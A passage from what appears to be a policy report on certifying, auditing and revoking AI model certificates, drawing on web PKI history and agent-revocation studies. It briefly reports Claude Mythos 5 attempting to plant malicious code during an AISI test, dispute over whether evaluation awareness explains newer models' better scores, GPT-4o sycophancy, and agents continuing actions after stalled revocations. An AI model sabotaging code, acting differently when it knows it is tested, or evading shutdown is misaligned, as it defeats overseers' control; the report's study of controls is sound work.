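If a laboratory tested the model with transformers and certified only the weights, a gate would admit all six systems based on a score that two of them do not reach. The same model's vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safety training also varied by 8.9 percentage points. The 16.6-point gap between the best and worst scores in the table was the largest in the study's main benchmarks. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the six scores on the same mathematics test differed by only 0.1 points, so a software change that matters for one model can be harmless for another.

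A certificate could instead cover a range of configurations, specifying the weights and listing the serving programs and system prompts that may be used with them. The issuer would test across the range and certify the lowest score. For the DeepSeek model, that would be 61.9 percent for all six serving programs, or 78.2 percent if the certificate excluded LMDeploy and Ollama. Mei and colleagues similarly define an honest provider as one whose answers could have come from any configuration on an approved list.

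A certificate that covers a range can include many configurations. Six programs, four prompts and three settings make 72, so an issuer would probably test a sample and accept some risk about the rest. Still, a range seems the most practical choice for a hosted model that changes often, because the vendor can make the changes the issuer has already considered and the gate can refuse any others.

Ristea and Mavroudis's definition allows for this approach. They count a resolution as unstable only when the same name leads to "materially different" configurations, but do not say how to decide what is material. Whether a change is material depends on the claim. A new filter for song lyrics should make little difference to a score for medical summaries, but it could invalidate a claim about how often the model refuses harmless requests.

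### Which changes should require a new test

Abraham and Bucknall find that current rules rely on phrases such as "material change" and "substantial modification" without tying them to clear behavioural thresholds. They propose three triggers:

- **Capability.** If a change moves benchmark scores or refusal rates beyond a set limit, or adds a dangerous ability, the provider must repeat the full evaluation.
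- **Drift.** If the answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift beyond a limit, the provider must update its documentation.
- **Component.** If the provider changes a part such as the system prompt, a filter, retrieval, routing or access to tools, it must disclose the change within a fixed period.

The GPT-4o update shows a weakness in this scheme. OpenAI's tests looked good, so a capability trigger based on them would probably not have required a new evaluation. A drift trigger might have detected the change in tone but would have required only new documentation. Someone should at least investigate a large drift before the gate continues to rely on the certificate's old score. Abraham and Bucknall also acknowledge that providers could tune their models to the fixed prompts, and suggest rotating the prompts or keeping some private.

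The capability trigger also requires someone to run tests after a change to find out whether a full test is needed. A short check would save money but miss small declines. With 100 summaries, a score of 94 percent has a margin of error of about five points, so the check could easily miss a fall to 90. The issuer could reserve short checks for changes it expects to be minor, and require all 500 summaries after any change to the weights. It could also agree a list of permitted changes in advance, as the FDA does for some medical devices.

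All these rules depend on the issuer learning about the change. Outside monitoring of the kind Chauvin and colleagues describe could detect some changes a provider fails to report, and the issuer could then decide whether to withdraw the certificate.

### Agents with memory and changing tools

An agent can change without any update from its provider. If it stores notes about its user, every conversation changes what it will read before the next answer. OpenAI found that in some cases users' stored memories made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased the problem broadly. Two people using the same weights and system prompt on the same day could therefore see different behaviour.

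A certificate tied to the agent's exact memory would lapse after the first conversation, but one that ignored memory would describe an agent with no history, and few users would still have such an agent after the first week. An issuer could test the agent with varied sample memories, including some planted by an attacker, and certify the worst result. The certificate could also limit what the agent may store or require it to clear its memory between patients. A gate can enforce these limits more easily than it can predict how a year of stored notes will affect the agent.

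Some changes to a certified system are desirable. A hospital wants its agent to read this week's drug warnings, so a certificate that froze the drug database would make the agent less safe. A better certificate would name the database and the organisation that maintains it, but let the contents change. The hospital would then rely on that organisation to maintain the database carefully, as well as on the test.

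Changes to tools are harder to detect because other companies often run them. An agent's list of tools can stay the same while the company that runs one of them replaces the model behind it. The hash in Zhou's certificate covers the agent's list of tools, so it would show that a tool had been added but not that a model had been replaced, unless the tool's operator also supplied an attestation. A rule that gives the provider days to disclose changes is too slow when an agent installs a tool in the middle of a task. Before each sensitive action, the gate would have to check the agent's current list against the certified one and refuse any tool that was not part of the test.

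## Who issues certificates and who checks the issuers

A certificate is only as reliable as the party that signs it, even if it lists every approved configuration of a model. A developer could sign for its own model, or a chip maker could sign for what its hardware ran. A private auditor or a public authority could examine someone else's system and sign the result. These issuers differ in what they can find out and in what they would lose by making a mistake.

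| Issuer | What it can know | Who pays it | What it loses if it is wrong | Who supervises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Nearly everything, including the weights, the training and its own failed tests | Customers who buy the model | Reputation, and fines under some laws | Mostly itself, with regulators in a few places |
| Hardware maker | Which software a chip loaded, but not whether that software is safe | Chip buyers | Sales | Mainly outside researchers who look for flaws |
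| Private auditor or standards body | Whatever the client shows it, plus the results of its own tests | Usually the company it assesses | Accreditation and future clients | Accreditation bodies and, soon, some US states |
| Public authority | Whatever the law or the developer lets it see | Taxpayers, or fees from the industry | Public confidence, but seldom money | Courts and legislators |

A model's developer knows the most about it but is also the least independent issuer of its certificates. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI safety law, notes that developers hold much of the relevant technical expertise. But a California legislator quoted in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* objects to letting the industry "grade its own homework". Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Third-Party Assurance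 of AI Systems* that reviewers inside a company may have conflicts of interest, while outsiders may lack critical data.

Two honest issuers can also read the same evidence differently. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic and AISI later replayed the incident. Anthropic found that its newer models started the attack between 0 and 13 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for Mythos 5, and doubted that awareness of being tested explained the difference. AISI thought this was unclear, because the newer models talk about being evaluated far more often. Anthropic could therefore have signed a certificate recording better behaviour that AISI might have declined to sign.

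AISI also needs the developer's consent to test a model before release. Brinsa cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access, for reasons Anthropic has not explained. An issuer in that position can certify only the models developers choose to submit.

Public authorities have mostly avoided vouching for particular models outside fields such as medical devices, so most of the signing falls to private auditors. A US order of June 2026 set up voluntary government reviews of the most capable models but did not authorise licensing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has drafted a framework of criteria for others to use in their assessments, as usd's *A5* (2026) reports. California will approve auditors, but its law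 requires a prominent notice that the published criteria are not a state endorsement of any AI system.

### What auditors offered in late 2026

The British Standards Institution (BSI), a standards body that also sells assessments, launched three AI assurance schemes in October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes what each covers. The table compares them with three other arrangements.

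| Scheme | Type | What the assessor examines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI, high-risk biometric systems | Product | Technical documents, quality management and, where applicable, the model and its data | Certificate and attestation |
| BSI, language-model performance | Application | Correctness, consistency, relevance, toxicity and quality of summaries | Evaluation report |
| BSI, risk management | Process for one product | How well the developer identifies and controls risks | Certificate, report and a "Mark of Trust" |
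| ISO 42001, as held by IBM for its Granite models | Process | Policies, data practices and safeguards | Certificate |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Process | Compliance with a state law, and internal controls | Report, published with redactions |
| White House Accord | Process | Whether safety controls, monitoring and detection work | Reports to a committee of the company's board |

Only BSI's second scheme resembles the laboratory test in the hospital example. It covers a finished application, including the customer's own data, prompts, retrieval and filters, so it certifies the system people use rather than the model alone. Its report would still go out of date when the customer changed the prompt.

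The biometric scheme is a pilot that only helps companies prepare for the checks the EU's AI Act requires, because BSI is not yet a Notified Body (an organisation authorised to carry out those checks). The EU has postponed its rules for this group of systems, listed in Annex III of the Act, until 2 December 2027.

Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that the audit examined Granite's management system, although they also write that the certification "applies to IBM Granite language models". The audit firm Schellman finished in under three months and found no departures from the standard. The certificate is some evidence that IBM has orderly procedures, but a router can't use it to estimate how often Granite gives a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues, whose method examines both a developer's process and its results, consider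 it widely accepted that a better process causes better results. They do not claim to show this, and say that proving it would take long studies across many fields.

The Illinois law, which the governor signed in July 2026, also concerns the company more than the model. Each year, an independent auditor must examine whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law and explain any deviations. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can break the law by failing to hire an auditor or to publish a compliant report.

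In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord, a voluntary one-page agreement. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors could be in place before the standards. The signatories will also meet regularly to set standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so the audited companies will help write the rules they follow.

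The descriptions of these six arrangements don't mention a result that software can check, or a hash that ties the result to a running model. IBM digitally signs its Granite models, but that signature is only a claim about the file.

Audit results would be fairly easy to make machine-readable. From 2029, a new California law will require every report from a covered AI audit to include a signed and dated compliance statement, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An auditor could issue the same statement as a certificate containing a hash of the report and an expiry date. A certificate from a process audit would cover the company's controls, so a gate could use it to decide which suppliers to consider but would need other evidence to choose a model.

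### Supervising the auditors

Private auditors already answer to accreditation bodies. Schellman, for example, has accreditation from ANAB, an American body that checks certifiers. Accreditation shows that a certifier is competent to apply a standard, but an audit against a process standard still doesn't test how an AI system behaves.

California is adding state supervision. From 2029, anyone who sells a covered AI audit there must register. An auditor may not review its own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. A second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier of state-designated auditors. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these auditors may accept payment from the companies they assess, but only at reasonable market rates and never on terms that depend on the result. The state must write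 procedures for suspending an auditor that has conflicts of interest, misrepresents its findings or neglects its own cybersecurity.

These rules address independence more directly than access. The Illinois law sets access requirements for its audits, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). California's governor has asked for recommendations on placing state-designated auditors inside the leading AI companies. Those auditors would see more, but they could also become more dependent on the people they assess.

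### How one weak issuer endangers a whole list

Web browsers show the risk of relying on a long list of issuers. A browser comes with a list of certificate authorities, the companies that sign websites' certificates. Traditionally, any of them could sign a certificate for any site, and the browser would accept it. An attacker could therefore impersonate Google by breaking into the least secure company on the list, even if Google had never used that company.

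Long lists are riskier than they look. Suppose a browser trusts 100 issuers, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. (The numbers are invented.)

The Dutch issuer DigiNotar failed in this way in 2011. Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report of the security company that investigated, reconstructs the attack:

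- **17 June:** an intruder entered DigiNotar's public web servers.
- **1 July:** the intruder reached the protected part of the network that contained the signing servers.
- **10 July:** the intruder issued the first false certificate.
- **19 July:** DigiNotar detected the breach. It revoked the false certificates it knew of and, by the end of the month, believed it had contained the problem.
- **28 August:** someone publicly posted a false certificate for Google's sites that DigiNotar had not revoked.

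Attackers had already used that certificate for weeks to intercept traffic meant for Google. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95 percent of them in Iran, though several people can share an address and one person can use several. The attackers may have captured some victims' passwords. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities about the attack.

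Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others, because the intruder had taken control of all eight signing servers and could alter their activity logs, which DigiNotar generally stored on the servers themselves. Some false certificates might have looked identical to genuine ones apart from the key. Nobody could then rely on any certificate from the affected servers, so the remedy was to revoke them all and remove DigiNotar from the trust lists. The company went bankrupt. Its honest customers also suffered, including the Dutch government, which used DigiNotar's certificates for its online services.

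Google engineers responded by developing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for web certificates. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has rejected newly issued certificates that lack proof that they are in such logs. The logs do not stop an issuer from signing a false certificate, but a site's owner can search them for certificates it never requested. If Chrome had required logging in 2011, the intruder would have had to either log the false Google certificate, where Google could find it, or use one that Chrome would reject.

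Browser makers can also remove an issuer, but this is harder when the issuer is large. In 2015 Symantec signed just under a third of the certificates in use on public websites. The major browser makers began withdrawing trust from Symantec in 2017, after serious problems with how it managed issuing, and finished in 2021. An AI issuer that certified a third of the models in use would be similarly hard to remove, because removing it would leave many routers with too few models to choose from.

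Public logs would also be less useful for AI certificates than for website certificates, because they would expose forged certificates better than lenient ones. Google has a strong reason to look for false certificates in its own name. An AI developer would report a forged certificate that harmed its model's reputation, but it has little reason to report one that gives its model too high a score. A hospital relying on that certificate could find it in the log but couldn't tell that the score was too high.

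### What an issuer is trusted to know

In 2000, the security researchers Carl Ellison and Bruce Schneier asked what people were trusting web issuers to do. They noted that in cryptography, calling an issuer "trusted" means only that it handles its own private keys well. DigiNotar failed to do this, but even an issuer that protects its keys perfectly can sign claims it doesn't know to be true. A web certificate might give a company's name and its site's address, but none of the issuers on the browsers' lists was an organisation that registers companies or assigns addresses. Every issuer's statement of practice that Ellison and Schneier had read also disclaimed all liability.

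The hospital gateway's second check already applies this question to AI, because the hospital accepts each issuer only for certain kinds of claim.

Some web issuers had a better-informed organisation check the facts, then signed what it reported. Ellison and Schneier considered this less secure than having that organisation sign for itself, because the issuer could sign facts that nobody had checked. The same weakness would arise if one large AI platform signed scores for many small laboratories. The gate could avoid it by requiring each laboratory's own signature.

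Issuers' names can also be ambiguous. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which drafted the criteria mentioned earlier, shares the initials BSI with a company that sells assessments. A trust list that stored "BSI" instead of a particular key could confuse the two.

### Why weak vetting attracts the worst applicants

An issuer can protect its keys and sign only for subjects it understands, yet still certify mostly those that least deserve it. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found this pattern among websites displaying privacy seals from organisations such as TRUSTe and BBBOnLine.

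Edelman used ratings from a company called SiteAdvisor as an independent measure of which sites deserved trust. Its software visited sites automatically, gave a different email address to each web form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman matched the ratings of about half a million popular sites with the seal organisations' lists of members.

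| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

that is, if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one. For TRUSTe the reverse was true. About 0.17 percent of trustworthy sites had its seal, compared with 0.38 percent of untrustworthy ones, so a well-informed visitor should have become more suspicious on seeing it. The result held when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and among only the more complex sites. BBBOnLine's members did better than average, but with only three untrustworthy sites among them, the difference could be chance.

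Economists call this pattern adverse selection. A dubious shop gains much more from a seal than a well-known, honest shop that customers already trust, and if the vetting is weak, it can get the seal just as easily. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' accounts of their own practices, while BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in more detail. TRUSTe also had little financial reason to be strict. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman points out that issuers earn a fee for each certificate and nothing for rejecting an applicant. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It decided that none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onward required a member to change anything.

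The problem grew over time. Edelman rated none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 as untrustworthy, but 3.4 percent of its 1,554 members in January 2006. This comparison assumes that sites with bad ratings had always behaved badly. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites could exploit until the public noticed.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when Edelman first published them. It said that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. But an issuer can refuse that many applicants and still end up with members that are worse than average if its applicants are bad enough. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor's ratings covered spyware and excessive email, which TRUSTe's rules did not restrict. The study therefore shows that the seal was a poor guide to how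 sites treated their visitors, but it does not show that TRUSTe misapplied its own rules. Edelman discloses in the paper that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

Stricter vetting limited how many applicants BBBOnLine could certify. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates, had a backlog and eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

### Whether the same would happen with AI

Several conditions behind TRUSTe's problem already exist in AI. Developers usually pay their own auditors and can choose among competitors. DEKRA, SGS and two German TÜV companies offer services similar to BSI's. *PKI considered harmful*, a critique of web certificates, quotes the cryptographer Matt Blaze's remark that a commercial issuer "protects you from anyone whose money it refuses to take". An auditor that hopes for repeat business has a reason not to refuse a client a certificate. IBM describes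 a "long-term relationship" with Schellman. This does not prove anything improper, but a strict verdict could put such a relationship at risk.

How the auditor charges affects who applies. Suppose a certificate would bring a careless developer $30,000 in extra business, and the fee is $8,000. (Both figures are invented, and the example ignores other costs.) If the developer pays only when it passes, its expected gain is

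*q* × ($30,000 − $8,000)

where *q* is its chance of passing. This is positive for any *q* above zero, so it may as well try. If the fee is due whatever the result, the expected gain becomes

*q* × $30,000 − $8,000

which is positive only if *q* is above 27 percent. California's ban on fees that depend on results therefore helps twice: the auditor has less reason to approve a bad system, and a developer with a bad system has less reason to apply. It works only if the test is hard enough for careless developers to fail most of the time.

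It also matters whether certification is compulsory. The Illinois law requires every large developer to have an audit, so the worst developers cannot be overrepresented among those audited, although each can still look for a lenient auditor. Audits are voluntary under SB 813, but a court may consider one relevant, though not conclusive, if someone sues over harm from an AI system. This could make audits most attractive to the companies that expect to be sued.

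Edelman suggests holding issuers liable for their worst mistakes and publishing the complaints they receive. Issuers of AI certificates could also publish how many applicants they refuse. Otherwise, a developer could fail with three auditors and show customers only the certificate from the fourth.

A router's owner can also repeat Edelman's comparison, which website visitors could not do. The hospital could have doctors check a sample of every model's summaries for errors, then compare the error rates of each issuer's certified models with those of uncertified models. It would have to give the uncertified models low-risk work or old records to avoid trying them on current patients. If one issuer's models did no better than the uncertified ones, the hospital could stop accepting that issuer's certificates for that task.

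### Who chooses the trusted issuers

Whoever writes a gate's list of trusted issuers has more power than any single issuer. Few people have looked at the list in their browser, so in practice a handful of browser makers decide which companies can issue certificates for websites. The same could happen with AI routers. Most hospitals would probably keep the default list from their router's supplier, and a supplier that also sells models would then be choosing who may certify its competitors' models.

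An attacker could also target the list. Ellison and Schneier warned that someone who can add a key to the list can issue certificates that the software will treat as genuine. Changes to the list therefore need at least as much protection as the issuers' own keys.

Smaller developers have particular reason to worry about who writes the list. In August 2026, the White House briefed leading AI companies on its framework for voluntary model reviews without publishing it. Nolan (2026) reports the resulting discontent in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* had earlier noted that companies left out of the briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to take part. The benchmark for qualifying for these reviews is classified, so developers cannot check the threshold themselves.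 Tom's Hardware also quotes a policy analyst who worries that officials could use their influence over early access against companies in conflict with the administration. The Accord raises a related problem, since its six signatories may attract antitrust complaints when they meet to set standards, as Crowell & Moring note.

Even a fair and public rule can exclude small companies. Illinois requires audits only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which partly spares smaller ones the cost. If routers demanded an Illinois-style audit from every supplier, the exempt companies would be at a disadvantage. A hypothetical $200,000 voluntary audit would equal 0.04 percent of annual revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold and 10 percent for a start-up with $2 million in revenue.

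SB 813 includes some protection against this. The state must publish its criteria for designated auditors, and its working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. A gate's owner could also accept results from a public test that was run inside a TEE, so a small developer would not need a well-known auditor to sign them. The owner would still have to decide whether the test was suitable and whether to trust the chip.

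The owner also has to decide how many issuers to put on the list. Each additional issuer makes it easier for small developers to get certified, but it also gives attackers another target and careless developers another chance of a lenient verdict. The list can differ by task. The hospital could accept twenty issuers for drafting appointment letters and only two for summarising patient records. It could also require a model to hold certificates from both before it can handle the records, so that a single breached or lenient issuer would not be enough to give it access. A start-up could then begin with the letters and pay for the two stricter certificates once it had the revenue.

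## How a certificate is revoked, and how fast

Even a careful issuer sometimes has to withdraw a certificate early, because someone has stolen a key or found a serious fault in a model. This does not change the copies that gates already hold. The signature still passes, and the expiry date may be months away. The hospital gateway's fifth check, whether the issuer has revoked the certificate, therefore needs newer information from outside.

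### Lists, queries and short lifetimes

An issuer of web certificates can publish a signed list of the certificates it has revoked or answer live queries about individual certificates. It can also issue certificates that expire so soon that it seldom needs to revoke them. The table compares these methods, with figures from Entrust's *Certificate Revocation and Suspension*, Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) and Let's Encrypt's *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*.

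| Method | Delay before a gate refuses | Cost | What the issuer learns about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary list | Up to 7 days | 300 MB for all the web's lists | Nothing about which sites the user visits |
| Firefox's compressed list | About 12 hours, plus the issuer's own delay | 300 kB a day | Nothing |
| Live query | Almost none, unless the gate reuses an old answer | About 100 ms per new connection | Which site the user is visiting, and from which internet address |
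| Six-day certificate | Up to 160 hours | Frequent renewal | Nothing |

Entrust makes a new list of revoked certificates every 24 hours, and each list is valid for a week. A gate that downloaded a list just before a revocation, and kept using it until it expired, could accept the revoked certificate for almost seven days. Entrust can publish an urgent list in under 15 minutes, but this helps only the gates that check for it.

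Browsers cannot download 300 MB of revocation data a day, so Google's Chrome receives a hand-picked selection. According to Mozilla, that selection covers about 35,000 of the web's four million revocations, or 1 percent. Mozilla instead compresses all four million for its Firefox browser, because about half come without a stated reason and nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous ones.

A list for AI models would be much shorter. With a 32-byte hash for each model, a list of 10,000 revoked models would take up 320 kB uncompressed, and a gate could download that every few minutes. Certificates for individual agents are a harder case, because a large company might start thousands of agents a day.

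Live queries give fresher answers but reveal the user's activity to whoever answers them. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason Let's Encrypt, a large nonprofit issuer, shut down its query service in August 2025. The service had been handling about 340 billion queries a month. If a hospital's gate sent a query for every request, the testing laboratory would learn which models the hospital used and how busy they were.

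The web is now moving towards short lifetimes. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records a vote by issuers and browser makers to shorten the longest permitted lifetime in stages, with no votes against. Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, gives the schedule:

| Certificate issued | Longest lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
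| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The Forum argues that a certificate describes the facts on the day it is issued and becomes less reliable with age. It also found that issuers do not consistently revoke certificates on time, even when they know exactly which ones to revoke.

Let's Encrypt has offered six-day certificates to all its users since January 2026. According to heise online's *Let's Encrypt*, they contain no address for a revocation list or a status query. But site owners have to opt in, and Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* states that the vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days.

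Short certificate lifetimes make everyone depend on the issuer's servers. AppViewX's *Let's Encrypt's May 13 Changes* reports that Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for about two and a half hours on 8 May 2026. A site that renewed its six-day certificate a day early would have had a valid certificate throughout, but every one-hour certificate would have expired before the service returned.

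A laboratory that issues AI safety certificates could sign the same score again each hour without repeating the test, as long as it knew of no reason to withdraw the score. The certificate should then show both the test date and the signing date, or an old result would look new.

### When the gate gets no answer

A gate that cannot reach the revocation service can either fail closed, refusing every request, or fail open, accepting certificates it could not check. Mozilla prefers failing closed wherever possible, according to *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox*. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) reports that most browsers fail open for live queries.

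Browsers had a practical reason to accept a certificate when a revocation query went unanswered. A single page can load material from dozens of sites, and each one might need a separate query. If browsers rejected every certificate they couldn't check, one slow issuer could make thousands of working sites unreachable. However, an attacker who can pass off a stolen certificate as genuine can usually block the query too, so the check fails when the user most needs it. Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* concludes that live queries were not making anyone more secure.

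A hospital can choose a middle course, because it deals with few issuers and has staff who can take over. Its gate could keep using the last good answer for a grace period and then refuse. The software in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) works this way with a limit of five seconds, and revocations took effect within 5.2 seconds. (The Sovereign Assurance Boundary's revocations usually took milliseconds, but on a single workstation.)

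The grace period could depend on the task. The hospital might allow a day for appointment letters, an hour for patient records and none for drug orders. An attacker who blocked the service could then use a revoked certificate to reach patient records for at most an hour. The attacker could still stop the record service by keeping the block up for more than an hour.

### What justifies revoking a model's certificate

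The web's rules for revoking certificates deal mostly with clear events. Under *Reasons for Revoking a Subscriber Certificate*, an issuer must revoke a certificate within 24 hours of getting evidence that someone has compromised the private key. It has up to five days for other problems, such as misuse or inaccurate contents. Anyone who finds a stolen key can prove the compromise by signing a message with the key, and the site's owner can hardly dispute that proof.

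Jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safety training, vary in how often they work and how harmful their results are. One might work in 2 of 100 attempts or in 80, and might produce a rude poem or instructions for a weapon. If any jailbreak were enough for revocation, few models would keep a certificate for long. The developer may also dispute the evidence, as when Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute drew different conclusions from the same replayed incident.

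A narrow certificate can remain true after someone finds a fault in the model. Suppose a researcher discovers that a common phrase in medical records makes model A invent allergies. The laboratory's certificate still correctly records that 94 percent of 500 test summaries had no important error. If certificates are revoked only for inaccurate contents, the laboratory would have no reason to revoke this one. An authority that had licensed the model could withdraw the licence, because a licence rests on a judgement that the new evidence can change. An issuer of test results would need to announce other grounds for revocation in advance, such as a score below 90 on a repeat test.

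*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists further triggers for agents, including a changed model or prompt, a leaked credential, corrupted memory and unusual tool calls. It also distinguishes suspended agents from retired ones. Suspension would suit disputed evidence, because the issuer could act quickly and reverse the decision later. One workable set of rules would be:

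| Who acts | Evidence needed | Effect | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate's owner | Any reasonable suspicion | The owner's gate stops using the model | The developer can ask the owner to reconsider |
| Developer | None, since it is withdrawing its own model | Revocation | None needed |
| Outside researcher | A failure that others can reproduce | The issuer must investigate by a deadline | The researcher can publish the evidence |
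| Issuer | Its own repeat of the failure | Suspension, then revocation | A second laboratory repeats the test |

Without the requirement to reproduce the failure, a competitor could get a rival's model suspended by submitting an invented transcript. The signed answers in the Attestable Audits design would help, because a researcher could use them to prove that the certified model gave the harmful answer. If the task is dangerous, the suspension should probably stay in force during an appeal. For a low-risk task such as appointment letters, the issuer could leave the certificate active until the second laboratory reports.

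The issuer also has to decide which models a revocation covers. A stolen key endangers the sites that use it, whereas a fault in a model's weights is present in every copy. Compressed and fine-tuned versions may have the same fault but different hashes, so a revocation list with only the original hash would miss them. The issuer would have to test those versions too, or suspend them until it could.

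### How many requests a faulty model serves

The number of requests that a model serves between the appearance of a fault and the last gate's refusal is

*N* = request rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to propagate)

Suppose model A handles 100,000 requests a day across all its customers. The issuer of its certificate has no revocation list and instead stops renewing the certificate, so a revocation can take up to the certificate's full lifetime to propagate. The detection and decision times below are invented.

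| Fault | Detect | Decide | Requests, six-day certificate | Requests, one-hour certificate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | 1 hour | 1 hour | 608,333 | 12,500 | 98% |
| Published jailbreak | 1 day | 1 day | 800,000 | 204,167 | 74% |
| Doubled error rate | 10 days | 5 days | 2,100,000 | 1,504,167 | 28% |
| Rare harmful tendency | 60 days | 10 days | 7,600,000 | 7,004,167 | 8% |

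The one-hour certificate almost eliminates the exposure from a stolen key but does little to limit the exposure from a fault that takes two months to find. For the doubled error rate, shortening the certificate from an hour to a minute would reduce exposure by about another 4,100 requests, while halving the detection time would reduce it by 500,000.

A hospital that relies on spot checks could realistically take ten days to detect that a model has got worse. Suppose model A's rate of important errors rises from 6 to 12 percent. Doctors check 20 summaries a day, or 200 in ten days, and raise an alarm if they find at least 21 errors in the 200. This rule gives a false alarm about 1 percent of the time when the rate is still 6 percent, and detects the doubled rate about three times in four. If 50 such hospitals pooled their results, they would reach 200 summaries in about five hours. At 100,000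 requests a day, this would spare patients nearly a million summaries from the faulty model, about 59,000 of which would contain an error that the original model would not have made.

Similarly, OpenAI took more than three days to make its first correction to the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but only about a day to restore the old model.

### Revocations that stop halfway

A revocation can also get stuck between the issuer and the gates. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, set up eight gates that controlled access to files and a database. Two relay servers each passed revocations to four of the gates. The researchers then blocked the connection between one relay and its gates.

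The relay still acknowledged and stored each revocation, so the sender's records showed a successful delivery. Its four gates kept admitting every call they received, 112 of the 225 calls in each of 30 rounds. A second set of machines gave the same result. The proportion depends on how the researchers divided the calls between gates and doesn't measure how often such failures happen. Once the researchers restored the connection, all eight gates refused every call.

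In another test, an agent could choose its next step after each response. When the revocation took effect, the agent made 31 more calls over 20 runs, and the gate refused them all. When the revocation got stuck, the agent made 344 more calls and changed files or database records 145 times.

Liu and colleagues would call a revocation complete only when every gate on a fixed list has confirmed it and separate records show no forbidden changes during a set period. This check misses any gate left off the list, but if the certificate has an expiry date, a gate that never receives the revocation message will still refuse the certificate once it expires, provided the gate's clock is right.

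### Agents already at work

Refusing an agent's next request does not necessarily stop work it has already started. Suppose the hospital's cardiology agent queues 40 letters for 6 p.m. and asks a scheduling agent to rebook some patients. At 5 p.m. the hospital revokes the cardiology agent's certificate and shuts the agent down. If the mail system checked permission only when it accepted the letters, it will still send them. The scheduling agent may also keep rebooking patients under its own credential. Shutting down everything the cardiology agent used would also stop the scheduling agent's work for the surgery department.

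Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose a way to stop the first department's work without stopping the second's:

1. A central ledger retires the cardiology permission and issues nothing new under it.
2. Every service that can act, such as the mail system, puts up a fence. From then on, it rejects any action that relies on the retired permission, including actions already in its queue.
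3. Each service accounts for the actions it accepted before its fence went up.
4. A coordinator checks that every message sent between services under the old permission has reached a known end: a service accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired.
5. A shared task may continue if another department's permission fully covers it, but the service must explicitly switch the task to that permission.

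A verifier then gives one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means the old permission can no longer cause any new action. "Not quiescent" means the verifier has found live work or a violation. If evidence is missing, the verdict is "indeterminate", no matter how long the verifier has waited.

Zhu and Wang tested the design on 17 cases, and all ended as expected. The most informative cases used an action that the agent had scheduled before anyone tried to stop it. The action went ahead in both cases that relied on a cancellation message, even though the agent's process acknowledged the message. It also went ahead when the ledger retired the permission but no fence was in place. The service rejected the action in both cases that combined the ledger with the fence. The tests ran on local software with harmless records instead of real letters or payments.

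Zhu and Wang prove that the verifier never gives a false "quiescent" verdict, provided that several conditions hold:

- The inventory includes every service and message channel that the old permission could reach.
- Every protected action passes through a fence that nobody can bypass.
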